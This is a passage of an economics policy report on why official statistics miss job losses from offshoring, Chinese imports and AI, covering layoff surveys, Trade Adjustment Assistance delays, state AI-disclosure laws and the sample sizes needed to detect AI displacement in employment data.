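From 2004 through 2011, employers attributed an average of 11,000 layoffs a year to moving work out of the country. The Congressional Research Service compares this with later estimates, based on differences between industries, that linked Chinese imports to the loss of about 76,000 manufacturing jobs a year over the same period. The import estimate is nearly seven times the employers' figure, although it covers only one country and one sector.

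The program's limited coverage explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Workplaces large enough to be included had 56 percent of the jobs, so scaling up in proportion would raise 11,000 to about 20,000. Employers that blamed import competition but hadn't moved any work themselves accounted for only 4,915 layoffs in 2004. All the layoffs that involved moving work, including moves within the United States, affected 73,217 people, which is still slightly fewer than 76,000. By 2011 the number affected had fallen to 31,135.

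The two figures also measure different things. The employers counted people they had laid off, while the import studies estimated how many more jobs there would have been without the imports. A factory that stops replacing workers who retire adds to the import studies' estimate but not to the employers' count.

The main explanation, though, is that employers can report only what they know about their own decisions. Suppose a retailer starts buying Chinese tables, and a furniture plant in North Carolina loses the order and lays off 200 people. The plant has not moved any work, so its manager truthfully answers no to both questions. The manager may blame imports, or may know only that orders are down. A sawmill that supplied the plant then lays off 60 people, and its manager knows only that a customer has stopped buying. Imports caused all 260 layoffs, but none counts as work moved abroad.

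Employers' stated reasons fit this explanation. In 2009, long mass layoffs affected 2.1 million people. Employers attributed 552,861 of these layoffs to insufficient demand, 3,192 to import competition and 744 to automation. For another 488,458, or 23 percent, they refused to give a reason or did not know it. The recession was the main cause of weak demand that year, but if imports had been behind just one in ten of the layoffs blamed on weak demand, the total due to imports would have been about 58,000.

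The figure for automation looks equally implausible as a total. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates imply that industrial robots alone eliminated roughly 30,000 jobs a year between 1993 and 2007. Those estimates cover a different period from the figure, and many of the jobs were in shops and other local businesses, whose owners could hardly have known that they were losing customers because of a robot in a nearby factory.

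### What happened to the jobs that could move abroad

For service jobs, the employers' low numbers may have been closer to the truth. In 2007 the economist Alan Blinder estimated that 22 to 29 percent of American jobs, roughly 30 to 40 million, were potentially offshorable or would become so within a decade or two. He scored occupations by whether the work had to be done in a particular place, as a janitor's does, and whether its quality would suffer if it were done remotely. He was estimating how many jobs could move, and expressly did not predict how many would.

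In *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, Ozimek (2019) compared the offshorability scores of 414 occupations with their job growth over the following decade and found no relationship. A *New York Times* article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019) reported that, of the 26 occupations that Blinder considered most offshorable and for which there were data, 15 grew and 11 shrank. The 26 occupations together lost fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years. Employment fell among data entry workers but grew among actuaries.

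Many of these jobs moved to people's homes rather than overseas. The share of employed Americans who worked at home rose from 3.3 percent in 2000 to 5.2 percent in 2017, and over the last decade of that period it rose most in the occupations with the highest offshoring scores. Upwork, an online marketplace for remote freelancers, published Ozimek's study and benefits from a favorable view of remote work, but the employment and work-at-home figures come from the Census Bureau.

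The comparison does not rule out that some American jobs went overseas. If employers needed 300,000 more programmers and hired 100,000 of them in India, the number of American programmers would still grow by 200,000. But a wave of offshoring as large as many people feared should have made the most offshorable occupations grow noticeably more slowly than the rest.

Congress was asking about service offshoring in 2004, and Ozimek's comparison came 15 years later. The technology boom and bust made earlier comparisons harder to interpret, and a year or two was too short to test a forecast covering the next decade or two.

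### Why the program ended

The Mass Layoff Statistics program never had secure funding. The government began keeping the figures in 1984, dropped them in 1992 for lack of money and revived them three years later, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Mass Layoffs Report Out of Work*. The Labor Department's training agency stopped paying for the program at the end of 2002, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2003) announced that it had found no other funding. Factories were losing jobs at an exceptional rate at the time. The program resumed in 2003 and filled in the missing months, but budget cuts in fiscal year 2004 removed government and farm employers from the detailed figures and ended data on closures of workplaces with 20 to 49 employees.

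Across-the-board federal spending cuts closed the mass layoff statistics program in 2013. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had to save more than $30 million, or 5 percent of its annual budget, by the end of September. *BLS 2013 Sequestration Information* (2013) explains that the bureau gave up the mass layoff figures, its statistics on environmental jobs and its international comparisons to protect its core programs. The last monthly layoff figures were due on June 21, 2013. When employers began to blame AI for layoffs a decade later, the government no longer had a program for phoning them to ask about the reasons.

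### What workers can report

The monthly household survey distinguishes workers who lost their jobs from those who quit, but Levine notes that interviewers do not ask the job losers why their employer let them go.

The Displaced Worker Survey goes a little further. Every two years since 1984, interviewers for the household survey have added questions for adults who lost a job in the previous three calendar years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as displaced if they lost the job for one of three reasons:

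- their plant or company closed down or moved
- there was not enough work for them to do
- their employer abolished their position or shift

All three describe what happened at the workplace but not what caused it. A machinist whose factory lost its customers to Chinese competitors would report a closure or insufficient work. An insurance clerk replaced by software and a manager who lost a job in a merger would probably both report an abolished position.

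The survey is most useful for tracking what happened to people afterward, because it also records whether they have found new jobs and what those jobs pay. It is too slow to serve as a warning. The January 2024 survey covered jobs lost from 2021 through 2023, and the results came out that August, more than three and a half years after the earliest losses.

Adding "new technology" to the list of reasons would help only when workers can see the cause. A translator who spends six months correcting a machine's translations before being dismissed probably knows why, but one whose agency loses its largest client may not. Graduates who apply for jobs that a company has decided not to fill have no job loss to report.

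The European Union instead collects announcements of job cuts and expansions. Since 2002 its research agency Eurofound has run the European Restructuring Monitor, a database of large cases that its correspondents find mainly in the news. A case normally qualifies if it involves at least 100 jobs, or at least a tenth of the workforce at a site with 250 or more employees. The correspondents sort cases by type, including closure, bankruptcy, offshoring, outsourcing and internal restructuring. Because offshoring is a separate category, the database can show cases of it soon after companies announce them. But it overrepresents large companies that make the news, and "internal restructuring" can cover almost anything, much as "reorganization" did in the American figures.

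### The layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The most widely quoted American figures on AI and layoffs also come from announcements. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a private firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, compiles the figures every month from news reports, company statements and securities filings. It has counted cuts attributed to AI separately since 2023.

*These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports the firm's latest count, in which employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts from January through November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. AI's share of all announced cuts rose from about 5 to 21 percent.

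AI's share of announced job cuts rose partly because other cuts fell. Employers announced 692,510 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, 41 percent fewer than a year earlier (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). Government cuts fell by 92 percent, from roughly 300,000 to 23,794, which accounts for more than half of the overall decline. Without government employers, AI's share would still have risen from about 6 to 21 percent, and the number of cuts attributed to AI more than doubled.

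The monthly figures are erratic. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November 2026, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). AI's ability to replace workers cannot have grown that much in a month, but a few large announcements can easily cause such a jump. That November, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Makers of consumer products announced 16,807 cuts that month, their highest total since at least 2012, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had more cuts than any other state.

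Companies may publicize plans like this years before the jobs disappear, so announcements are an unusually early source but a poor measure of how many people have lost their jobs. Levine points out that companies may not carry out their plans, and that nobody systematically checks whether they did.

The AI cuts announced in 2026 averaged about 13,000 a month, roughly a tenth of the margin of error on the monthly change in payroll jobs. Even if employers had made every announced cut immediately, the total would have been too small to detect in the national job figures.

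The change in which industries cite AI is more useful. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that in November consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were citing AI and linking it to long-term plans for how they organize work. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, the most on record for the industry. Economists could treat this as a reason to look more closely at particular insurance occupations, without relying on the totals.

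### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to keep quiet

Employers know more than anyone else about their own layoffs, but they have reasons both to exaggerate AI's role and to play it down. A company that blames AI may look innovative, while blaming falling sales, excessive hiring a few years earlier or government policy may worry investors or annoy politicians. The Congressional Research Service reports that critics call the exaggeration "AI-washing." It also says employers may play AI down to avoid turning their staff against the new tools or encouraging lawmakers who want to tax AI.

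Nobody knows how large either bias is, so nobody can correct the totals for it. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that labor data did not support attributing the cuts to AI. It cites Challenger, Gray & Christmas and Lightcast, a labor market data company, as saying that a layoff plan should name the work that AI is changing. This would make the attributions easier to check. If an insurer says that software now handles routine claims, for example, researchers can check whether it has stopped advertising for claims clerks. They would have nothing specific to test if it said only that it was reorganizing around AI.

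Honest employers may also disagree about what counts as the reason for a layoff. Suppose sales at a software company fall by 10 percent. Its managers would normally wait for a recovery, but new coding tools allow them to dismiss 200 programmers and still finish their projects. The layoff would not have happened without both weak sales and AI, but the company has to choose one if the form has room for only one reason. In the first 11 months of 2025, employers attributed 128,255 cuts to restructuring and 178,531 to closing a store, unit or department, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). AI may have played a part in some of those decisions, just as relocation led to many of the reorganizations of 2004.

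### Laws that require an answer

Several states have tried to make employers more forthcoming. Since 1989, federal law has required companies with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or major layoff. States receive these notices, so they can add questions to the forms.

In March 2025, New York began asking employers whether technological innovation or automation had contributed to their layoffs. Nearly a year later, no employer had said yes, even though companies across the country had publicly attributed tens of thousands of job cuts to AI in 2025.

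The contrast suggests that the answer depends on the audience. A press release is written for investors and customers, whereas a layoff notice is an official document that lawyers check and regulators or dismissed workers might later use. The contrast does not prove concealment, since New York has only a small share of the country's jobs and many of the announced cuts were elsewhere or had not yet happened. But a question cannot measure displacement if no employer answers yes to it.

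California followed on September 30, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring employers to disclose more when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. The law did not change which employers must give notice or the penalties for not giving it, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Giella counted three states with such disclosure requirements as of December 2026. Even complete disclosures would not automatically produce a national figure, because federal law does not require employers to file their notices in one place.

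New York's legislature went further in June 2026, when it passed the AI Labor Information Act. The act would require private employers with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Lawmakers were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it in early September, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026). In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2025 that would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter on layoffs due to AI, jobs left unfilled because of it, and people hired or retrained.

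Reports on hiring would capture jobs that employers never fill, which layoff notices cannot show. They would also be harder to complete accurately, because a company would have to estimate how many people it would have hired without AI. In 2011, employers could not give the number of layoffs for half of the relocations they reported, even though their own companies had already carried out those decisions.

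A law that requires employers to report why they cut jobs can't capture causes they don't know about. If a publisher starts using AI for its translations, the agency that used to do them may lay off 60 people, and it will accurately report that it lost a contract. The Congressional Research Service expects employers' explanations to miss much of AI's effect for this reason. It recommends measuring how companies adopt AI, how people's tasks change and how employment changes in each occupation.

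## How long did policy take to respond to past shocks?

In the United States, workers who lost jobs to past shocks waited years for Congress to pass or amend a law, then months for money or training. Congress sometimes acted before anyone had established why jobs were disappearing, and at other times let help run out long after economists had established the cause.

### Retraining for automation

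Policy responded fastest to automation, a threat that experts later judged exaggerated. President Kennedy signed the Manpower Development and Training Act in March 1962, mainly to retrain experienced workers whose skills automation had made obsolete. Four years later, the national commission on automation blamed the high unemployment on weak demand rather than automation.

As the economy recovered, many experienced workers found jobs without retraining, and officials gave more of the places to young people and disadvantaged adults. The courses still seem to have done some good. The economist Orley Ashenfelter followed people who started training in early 1964. In 1978 he estimated that men earned $150 to $500 a year more at first and about half that after five years, while women earned $300 to $600 a year more and their gains did not decline. A new skill can be useful whatever caused the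 unemployment, so training can help even when officials have misjudged the cause.

### Help for workers who lost jobs to imports

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, as an alternative to protecting industries with tariffs. Workers who lost their jobs because of trade could get up to 65 percent of their former wage for a year, along with free training and help with moving. Nobody received anything for the first seven years, according to *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (1987), a history by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress.

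The obstacle was the legal test, which required workers to show that imports had risen "in major part" because of tariff cuts in a trade agreement, and that these imports had caused their layoffs. Even a team of economists would have found this hard to prove. The Tariff Commission approved no petitions until 1969, when it reinterpreted the rules. By 1973 the union leader George Meany, who had called the assistance indispensable in 1962, was calling it "burial insurance." Only about 54,000 workers had qualified by early 1975.

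In 1974 Congress relaxed the test to require only that imports had "contributed importantly" to a layoff, and moved the decisions to the Department of Labor. Over the next seven years, 1.3 million workers qualified. Half of them qualified in 1980, when sales of Japanese cars were rising and American carmakers were laying people off. The program cost $1.6 billion that year.

The Reagan administration wanted to cut that spending. In 1981 Congress reduced the payments but left the eligibility test unchanged. The Department of Labor approved 81 percent of the workers who applied in 1980, 14 percent in 1981 and 12 percent in 1982. The number of car workers it approved fell from about 592,000 in 1980 to 65 in 1982. The department explained that many petitions now came from car dealers and parts makers, who did not qualify. But the Office of Technology Assessment found that only about 700 applicants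 in 1981 came from dealerships, and that the department had rejected assembly plants as often as parts makers.

### How a petition worked

By the early 2000s, as GAO's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2004) explains, a case went through four steps:

1. At least three workers, their union, their employer or a state agency sent a petition to the Department of Labor.
2. An investigator questioned the company and, if necessary, surveyed its customers or looked at figures for the whole industry.
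3. The department certified the group if competing imports had contributed importantly to the layoffs, or if the company had moved production abroad under certain conditions.
4. The state contacted the workers, told them about the benefits and checked whether each of them was eligible.

The mass layoff figures were limited because a manufacturer may know only that its orders have fallen, whereas its customers can tell an investigator that they now buy from China. By surveying customers, federal officials were attributing individual layoffs to imports throughout the China shock, usually within a few months, while economists were still years away from estimating the total.

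Adding up the cases could not have produced that total, because they covered only workers who petitioned. They also missed most suppliers. A 2002 reform opened the program to workers who made parts for any company with certified layoffs, but these workers made up only about 2 percent of those certified in fiscal year 2003. Some companies were unwilling or unable to name their suppliers. Acemoglu and his co-authors estimated that including suppliers more than tripled the count of jobs lost to Chinese imports.

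### How long workers waited

In the late 1970s, workers received their first payment 14 to 16 months after being laid off. Seven months typically passed before anyone filed a petition, often because the workers had never heard of the program. Decisions commonly took another five or six months, although the legal limit was 60 days, and payment took two or three more.

By then, 50 to 71 percent of recipients were working again, depending on the survey, and about two-thirds eventually returned to their old jobs. Payments meant to support workers during retraining had become lump sums for people who no longer needed it. Only 4 percent of certified workers entered training from 1975 to 1981, and most trainees in the last two years of that period paid their own tuition.

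The table shows how long the department took to decide on petitions. The figures from 2002 onward come from GAO.

| Period | Average time to decide | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | Often 5 to 6 months | 60 days |
| Fiscal year 2002 | 107 days | 60 days |
| Fiscal year 2003, after the reform | 38 days | 40 days |
| Fiscal years 2004–2006 | 32 days | 40 days |
| Petitions received April–June 2009 | 153 days | 40 days |
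| Petitions received April–June 2010 | 59 days | 40 days |

The improvement in 2003 shows that much of the delay was avoidable. Congress shortened the limit, and the department hired more investigators and gave them a timetable for each step. But the reform also set a deadline for workers to enroll in training, which was 16 weeks after the layoff or 8 weeks after certification, whichever was later. State officials told GAO that some workers rushed into unsuitable courses, while others missed the deadline and lost their extended income support.

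Limited funding also held up training. The number of people starting training rose by more than half in fiscal year 2002, to about 45,000, as factories cut jobs. Congress doubled the national training budget the following year. Even so, 19 states stopped enrolling workers at some point between fiscal years 2001 and 2003 because they lacked funds.

Service workers also had to wait for Congress. Until 2009, a programmer or call center worker whose job moved to India did not qualify for Trade Adjustment Assistance, because the program covered only companies that made goods. Congress changed this in February 2009, five years after it had asked GAO about service offshoring. According to GAO's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2012), petitions rose from 516 in one quarter to 1,706 in the next, when the change took effect. The increase partly reflected the recession, and about 500 petitioners had withdrawn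 and refiled their cases to get the new, higher benefits.

The law provided no money to hire investigators, and new ones needed about six months of training. The office reached full capacity in January 2010, eight months after the changes took effect and less than 14 months before Congress let them expire in February 2011. Congress restored most of them that October. Coverage of service workers shrank again in 2014 and returned in 2015 (Guth and Lee 2017, *A Brief History of the U.S. Trade Adjustment Assistance Program for Workers*).

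### Advance notice and the European fund

Advance notice of a layoff could save workers some of the seven months they lost before filing a petition. Members of Congress had proposed requiring employers to give this notice since the mid-1970s, but business groups opposed it. In May 1988 President Reagan vetoed a large trade bill, mainly because it required notice of plant closings. Congress then passed the requirement separately, and Reagan let it become law that August without signing it. It took effect in February 1989, some 15 years after the first proposals. Better statistics would hardly have sped this up, since everyone knew that plants were closing without warning and the dispute was about whether the government should interfere.

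The European Union created its Globalisation Adjustment Fund at the end of 2006 to help pay for retraining and job searches after large layoffs. At first, the fund normally covered only layoffs of at least 1,000 workers that were linked to changes in world trade. The threshold is now 200, and since 2021 layoffs caused by automation or any other major restructuring have qualified too. A national government applies for the money, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must both agree.

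The European Court of Auditors reported in 2013 that approval took about nine months on average, and that about a third of the money reimbursed income support that governments would have paid anyway. But governments can start helping workers before approval and claim the money back later, so workers don't necessarily have to wait.

Covering layoffs whatever their cause removes the delay of establishing what caused them. The United States also has a program for all laid-off workers, which had almost $1.5 billion in fiscal year 2004, slightly more than trade assistance. In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden proposed extending another such program, unemployment insurance, to 52 weeks when the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

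### Where the money went

Autor and colleagues measured how government payments changed in places hit by Chinese imports. They compared a commuting zone at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th, a difference of about $1,000 in imports per worker. The table shows the additional rise in annual payments per resident in the more exposed zone.

| Type of payment | Extra dollars per resident |
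|---|---|
| Medical benefits | 18.27 |
| Other income assistance | 15.04 |
| Social Security retirement benefits | 10.00 |
| Social Security disability benefits | 8.40 |
| Unemployment insurance and trade assistance | 3.65 |
| All payments | 57.73 |

Trade Adjustment Assistance accounted for only 23 cents. Disability benefits rose by more than 36 times as much, and people who start receiving them seldom go back to work. Much of the public response to the shock therefore came from programs for the sick, the poor and the retired. People could get these benefits without any official finding about China, because they qualified through their age, health or income.

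Annual earnings per adult fell by $549 in the more exposed zone relative to the less exposed one. A zone with 100,000 residents, 75,000 of them adults, would lose about $41 million a year in earnings, compared with $5.8 million in extra payments and $23,000 in trade assistance.

### Did trade assistance help the people who got it?

For most of the history of Trade Adjustment Assistance, nobody knew whether it helped the workers who took part. The Cato Institute calls the program a "notorious failure," citing studies for the Department of Labor that found participants ended up worse off than similar unemployed people. In the most thorough of these studies, published in 2012, the research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment insurance, and found that participants were still earning less in the fourth year after their layoffs.

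Matching can account for differences in age, schooling and past pay, but people who choose a long course may have already found that employers don't want their skills. Their later earnings would then be low with or without the program. People also lose wages while they train, so four years may be too short to judge the results.

In 2018, the economist Benjamin Hyman found a better comparison, using the fact that some investigators approved more petitions than others. Suppose one investigator approves 70 percent of petitions and another approves 60 percent of similar ones. If the first investigator's petitioners earn $5,000 more on average over the next ten years, the extra 10 approvals per 100 petitions must account for the difference, which implies a gain of $50,000 per approved worker. Using records of about 300,000 workers, Hyman estimated an actual gain of around $50,000 over ten years.

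This is the strongest evidence that the program helped, because workers do not choose their investigator, but it applies mainly to borderline cases, where the investigator assigned affected the decision. The yearly gain had disappeared by the tenth year, so the assistance sped up workers' recovery without permanently raising their pay.

Wage insurance, which Congress added for older workers in 2002, also looks promising. It pays half the difference between the old wage and a lower new one, up to $10,000 over two years. In 2024 Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the minimum age of 50. Eligible workers found work sooner and earned more in the long run, and wage insurance appears to have paid for itself. Only 11 percent of participants in trade adjustment programs received it in fiscal year 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade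 Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022).

### Would earlier recognition have changed the outcome?

The history of trade assistance suggests that a lack of knowledge was often not the obstacle to a policy response. Congress expanded the program in 2002, ten years before convincing studies of the China shock were available, and let it lapse ten years after they appeared.

The 2015 law that renewed the program also scheduled its lapse. In July 2021, service workers lost eligibility, as did most workers whose jobs moved to countries without an American free trade agreement, including China. On July 1, 2022, the Department of Labor had to stop approving petitions. The House had passed an extension twice in the preceding months, but neither bill became law. Congress had usually renewed the program alongside measures to expand trade, so the program may have lost support when such measures became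 unpopular.

The Department of Labor (2022) said the lapse in Trade Adjustment Assistance would affect nearly 100,000 workers a year. By March 2025, the department had 1,147 petitions on behalf of 192,296 workers that it was not allowed to investigate, according to its *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025). Not all of these workers would have qualified; GAO found that the department approved about two-thirds of petitions in fiscal years 2004–2006. The lapse also excluded workers covered by approved petitions who were still working on the day it took effect, such as 1,925 employees of the appliance maker Electrolux in Tennessee.

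When China joined the World Trade Organization, it agreed that the United States could temporarily limit imports of particular Chinese products that were disrupting the American market. Between 2002 and 2005, the US International Trade Commission found such disruption in four cases, and President George W. Bush declined to limit imports in all of them. President Obama imposed a tariff on Chinese tires in 2009. According to an estimate cited by the Cato Institute, the tariff cost consumers more than $900,000 a year for each job saved, partly because imports from other countries replaced Chinese ones.

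Cato also argues that rejecting permanent low tariffs for China in 2000 would not have saved most of the lost jobs, because imports were already growing fast and China's own reforms would have continued. The argument is persuasive about whether rejection would have stopped the shock, but less so about whether it would have slowed it. Pierce and Schott's evidence suggests that granting the low tariffs accelerated the job losses, and a slower decline would have given more workers time to retire or move to other jobs.

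Not knowing whether lost jobs would return probably did the most harm where people had to decide whether to wait. In the late 1970s, most workers who received trade assistance returned to their old employers, so waiting for a recall was often sensible. In early 2004, the Congressional Budget Office still expected some of the lost factory jobs to come back. If laid-off textile workers and state officials had known that those jobs would not return, the workers would have had a much stronger reason to retrain, and the officials would have had a stronger case for requesting training money.

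Economists' belief that displaced workers would move also affected what help seemed necessary. If people can easily leave a declining town, the government can help them individually and let the town shrink. Most people in the exposed places stayed, so there was a case for helping the places themselves, but few economists were making it in 2004.

Earlier recognition could have strengthened both arguments, but making up for the lost income would have required a much larger response. Even ten times as much trade assistance would have given the exposed zones only an extra $2.30 per resident each year, less than half a percent of what each adult was losing in earnings.

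## How large must AI job losses be before official data show them?

Recognizing past shocks earlier would at least have helped displaced workers decide whether to wait for their old jobs. How soon economists can recognize job losses from AI depends partly on how large the losses must be to stand out in the data. A loss of hundreds of thousands of jobs a year can go unnoticed in the monthly national figures. Comparing occupations isolates AI's effect better, but the comparisons economists have made so far could have missed a loss of a million jobs or more.

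### Why a monthly survey can miss a slow loss

A survey's standard error measures how much its estimates typically vary from sample to sample. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Notes for the Current Employment Statistics Survey* put it at 79,928 jobs for the establishment survey's estimate of the monthly change in total payrolls. The margin of error at 90 percent confidence is 1.645 times that, or about 130,000 jobs. If employment did not change, the survey would still show a change larger than this about one month in ten.

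The survey can reliably detect a loss only if it is considerably larger than the margin. If the true loss were exactly equal to the margin of 130,000, half of all possible samples would show a smaller loss, so the survey would miss it half the time. Statisticians usually want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a change, called 80 percent power. The smallest change that meets this standard, the minimum detectable effect, is about 1.5 times the margin here.

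A steady loss eventually exceeds the margin of error, because the loss accumulates faster than the margin grows. The table uses the slightly smaller margins for September 2026 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment by industry, monthly changes, with confidence intervals* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from those margins.

| Period | Margin of error on the change in jobs | Steady monthly loss that equals the margin | Steady monthly loss with an 80 percent chance of detection |
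|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 122,300 | 122,300 | 185,000 |
| 3 months | 168,900 | 56,300 | 85,000 |
| 6 months | 215,200 | 35,900 | 54,000 |
| 12 months | 280,800 | 23,400 | 35,000 |

If AI eliminated 20,000 jobs a month and nothing else changed, total employment would be 240,000 lower after a year, still within the margin of error. The 76,000 manufacturing jobs a year that economists later linked to Chinese imports would have been far too few to detect in total employment, but they would have slightly exceeded the current margin of 63,500 for a year's change in manufacturing jobs.

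These thresholds are for detecting whether employment rose or fell, but factors other than AI always affect employment too. AI's effect is the difference between actual employment and what it would have been without AI. Payrolls grew by 496,000 in the year to September 2026. If AI eliminated 300,000 jobs in that time, payrolls would otherwise have grown by about 800,000, but no survey can measure what would have happened without AI.

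Figures for single industries can reveal smaller job losses. The information industry, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data processing, lost 10,000 jobs in September 2026, less than its monthly margin of error of 15,200. Over 12 months it lost 120,000, three times the margin for that period. The survey clearly detected a decline, but it could not show whether AI was responsible.

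The unemployment rate has a similar threshold. According to a 2026 Bureau of Labor Statistics note on small movements in the rate, a monthly change had to reach 0.21 percentage points in September 2025 to be statistically significant. Only two monthly changes between January 2024 and March 2026 were large enough. A change of 0.21 points is about 360,000 people in a labor force of about 171 million, the size implied by the 7.2 million unemployed people and 4.2 percent unemployment rate in the Bureau's *Employment Situation Summary* for July 2025.

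Changes over three months are more informative than monthly changes. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding Statistical Significance in Monthly Unemployment Data* (2026) recommends looking for a sustained movement of at least 0.3 percentage points in the unemployment rate, or about 510,000 people. It also finds that falling response rates have made the survey only slightly less precise. Between February 2022 and June 2025, the response rate fell from 73.7 to 67.4 percent, and the threshold for a monthly change rose from 0.18 to 0.21 points.

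### Comparing exposed and unexposed workers

An exposure comparison can remove some of the influence of the business cycle. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, designed one for Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. They wanted to have a method in place before AI had large effects on employment, so that later results would be easier to interpret. They measure each occupation's exposure in four steps:

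1. List the occupation's tasks, using a database that covers about 800 American occupations.
2. Keep the tasks that a language model could help people do at least twice as fast, according to ratings from an earlier study.
3. Check which of these tasks people actually use Claude for at work. A task counts fully if Claude does it automatically and half if Claude only assists.
4. Average the results, weighting each task by the share of working time it takes.

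Suppose a clerk spends 40 percent of the week on tasks that Claude does automatically, 20 percent on tasks where it assists and the rest on tasks it doesn't touch. Assisted tasks count half, so the clerk's occupation has an exposure of 50 percent. Computer programmers have the highest actual exposure, at 75 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and bartenders, have zero exposure.

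The researchers then use the household survey, which asks unemployed people about their last job. They compare the unemployment rate of the most exposed quarter of workers with that of workers with no exposure, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They estimate, based on the uncertainty in this comparison, that it could detect a relative rise of about one percentage point in the exposed group's rate. They call this a ballpark figure that will change as new data arrive.

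A quarter of a labor force of 171 million is about 43 million people, so each percentage point of unemployment in the exposed group is about 430,000 people. If that group's unemployment rate rose from 3 to 4 percent while the other group's stayed the same, its number of unemployed would rise from 1.3 million to 1.7 million. The national rate would rise by only a quarter of a point, half the increase at which the Sahm rule signals a recession.

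Massenkoff and McCrory also consider a "Great Recession for white-collar workers," in which the exposed group's unemployment rate doubles from 3 to 6 percent, just as the national rate doubled from 5 to 10 percent after 2007. That would add about 1.3 million unemployed people, and their method should detect it. In a more extreme case, the most exposed tenth of all workers lose their jobs. Unemployment in the most exposed quarter would then rise to 43 percent and the national rate from 4 to 13 percent, which would be obvious without a statistical test.

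The threshold of 430,000 makes the method look more sensitive to job losses than it is, because it counts people who are unemployed at the same time, and people keep leaving unemployment. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, a 2026 paper by Meng and Chen of New York University, uses a monthly exit rate from unemployment of 45 percent. At that rate, about 190,000 exposed workers would have to become unemployed every month, or 2.3 million a year, to keep an extra 430,000 people unemployed. A shock that put 76,000 people a year out of work would add only about 14,000 to the number unemployed at any time, which would raise the unemployment rate in a group of 43 million by 0.03 percentage points.

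Displaced workers may well take longer than average to find work, which would make their job losses easier to detect. If only 20 percent left unemployment each month, the losses would become detectable at about 86,000 newly unemployed people a month, which is still about a million a year.

Losses confined to a few occupations are also hard to detect in such a large group. If all 400,000 workers in an exposed occupation became unemployed at once, the group's rate would rise by 0.9 points, slightly less than the threshold. Massenkoff and McCrory also repeat their analysis for narrower groups, down to the most exposed 5 percent of workers, but these groups include fewer people in the survey, so their unemployment rates are less precise.

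The estimate also depends on when job losses occur, because it averages the gap between the two groups over the whole period since ChatGPT's release. If AI had no effect for three years and then raised the exposed group's rate by 3 points for three months, the average would rise by only about 0.2 points. Those three months would look unusual on a chart, but they would contain too few interviews for a precise estimate.

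The two groups also differ in ways that have nothing to do with AI. Exposed workers earn 47 percent more on average, and 17.4 percent of them have graduate degrees, versus 4.5 percent of unexposed workers. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among unexposed workers, who are more likely to work in person. Another recession that hit restaurants harder than offices could therefore hide an effect of AI, and a recession that hit offices harder could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

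How exposure translates into lost jobs is also uncertain. The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that in some jobs, AI may affect employment only once it has reached every task. If they are right, an occupation with 75 percent exposure might lose few jobs for years and then many at once, so small losses today would be a poor guide to later ones.

### What a finding of no effect leaves possible

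Most studies of this kind have found no clear relative fall in employment in exposed occupations. Such a null result may mean that AI has had no effect, or that the study was too imprecise to detect one. Meng and Chen ask how large an effect the null results rule out.

How much people use AI at work is a starting point for judging what would count as a large job loss. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a quarterly online survey of American adults aged 18 to 64. According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2 percent in late 2024 to 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The share of all work hours in which people used it rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent.

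The survey also asks users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. Their answers imply that AI saved 1.4 percent of all work hours in late 2024 and 2.2 percent by the second quarter of 2026 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, 2026).

Workers can use the time they save to produce more, do better work or take longer breaks. Meng and Chen use the extreme case, which they call full conversion, in which employers reduce employment by the full amount of time saved. A 2.2 percent cut in the work of about 164 million employed people would equal roughly 3.5 million jobs.

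The researchers reconstructed two earlier comparisons with household survey data, one by the Budget Lab, a research center at Yale, and one by the economist Bharat Chandar. Their calculation for Chandar's comparison works like this:

1. Between late 2022 and early 2025, employment in the most exposed quarter of occupations grew by about 0.6 percent relative to the least exposed quarter. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a relative fall of 4.9 percent to a relative rise of 6.3 percent.
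2. The two groups' exposure differs by 31 percentage points. If time spent using AI is proportional to exposure, workers in the more exposed group spend about 11 percentage points more of their working time with AI.
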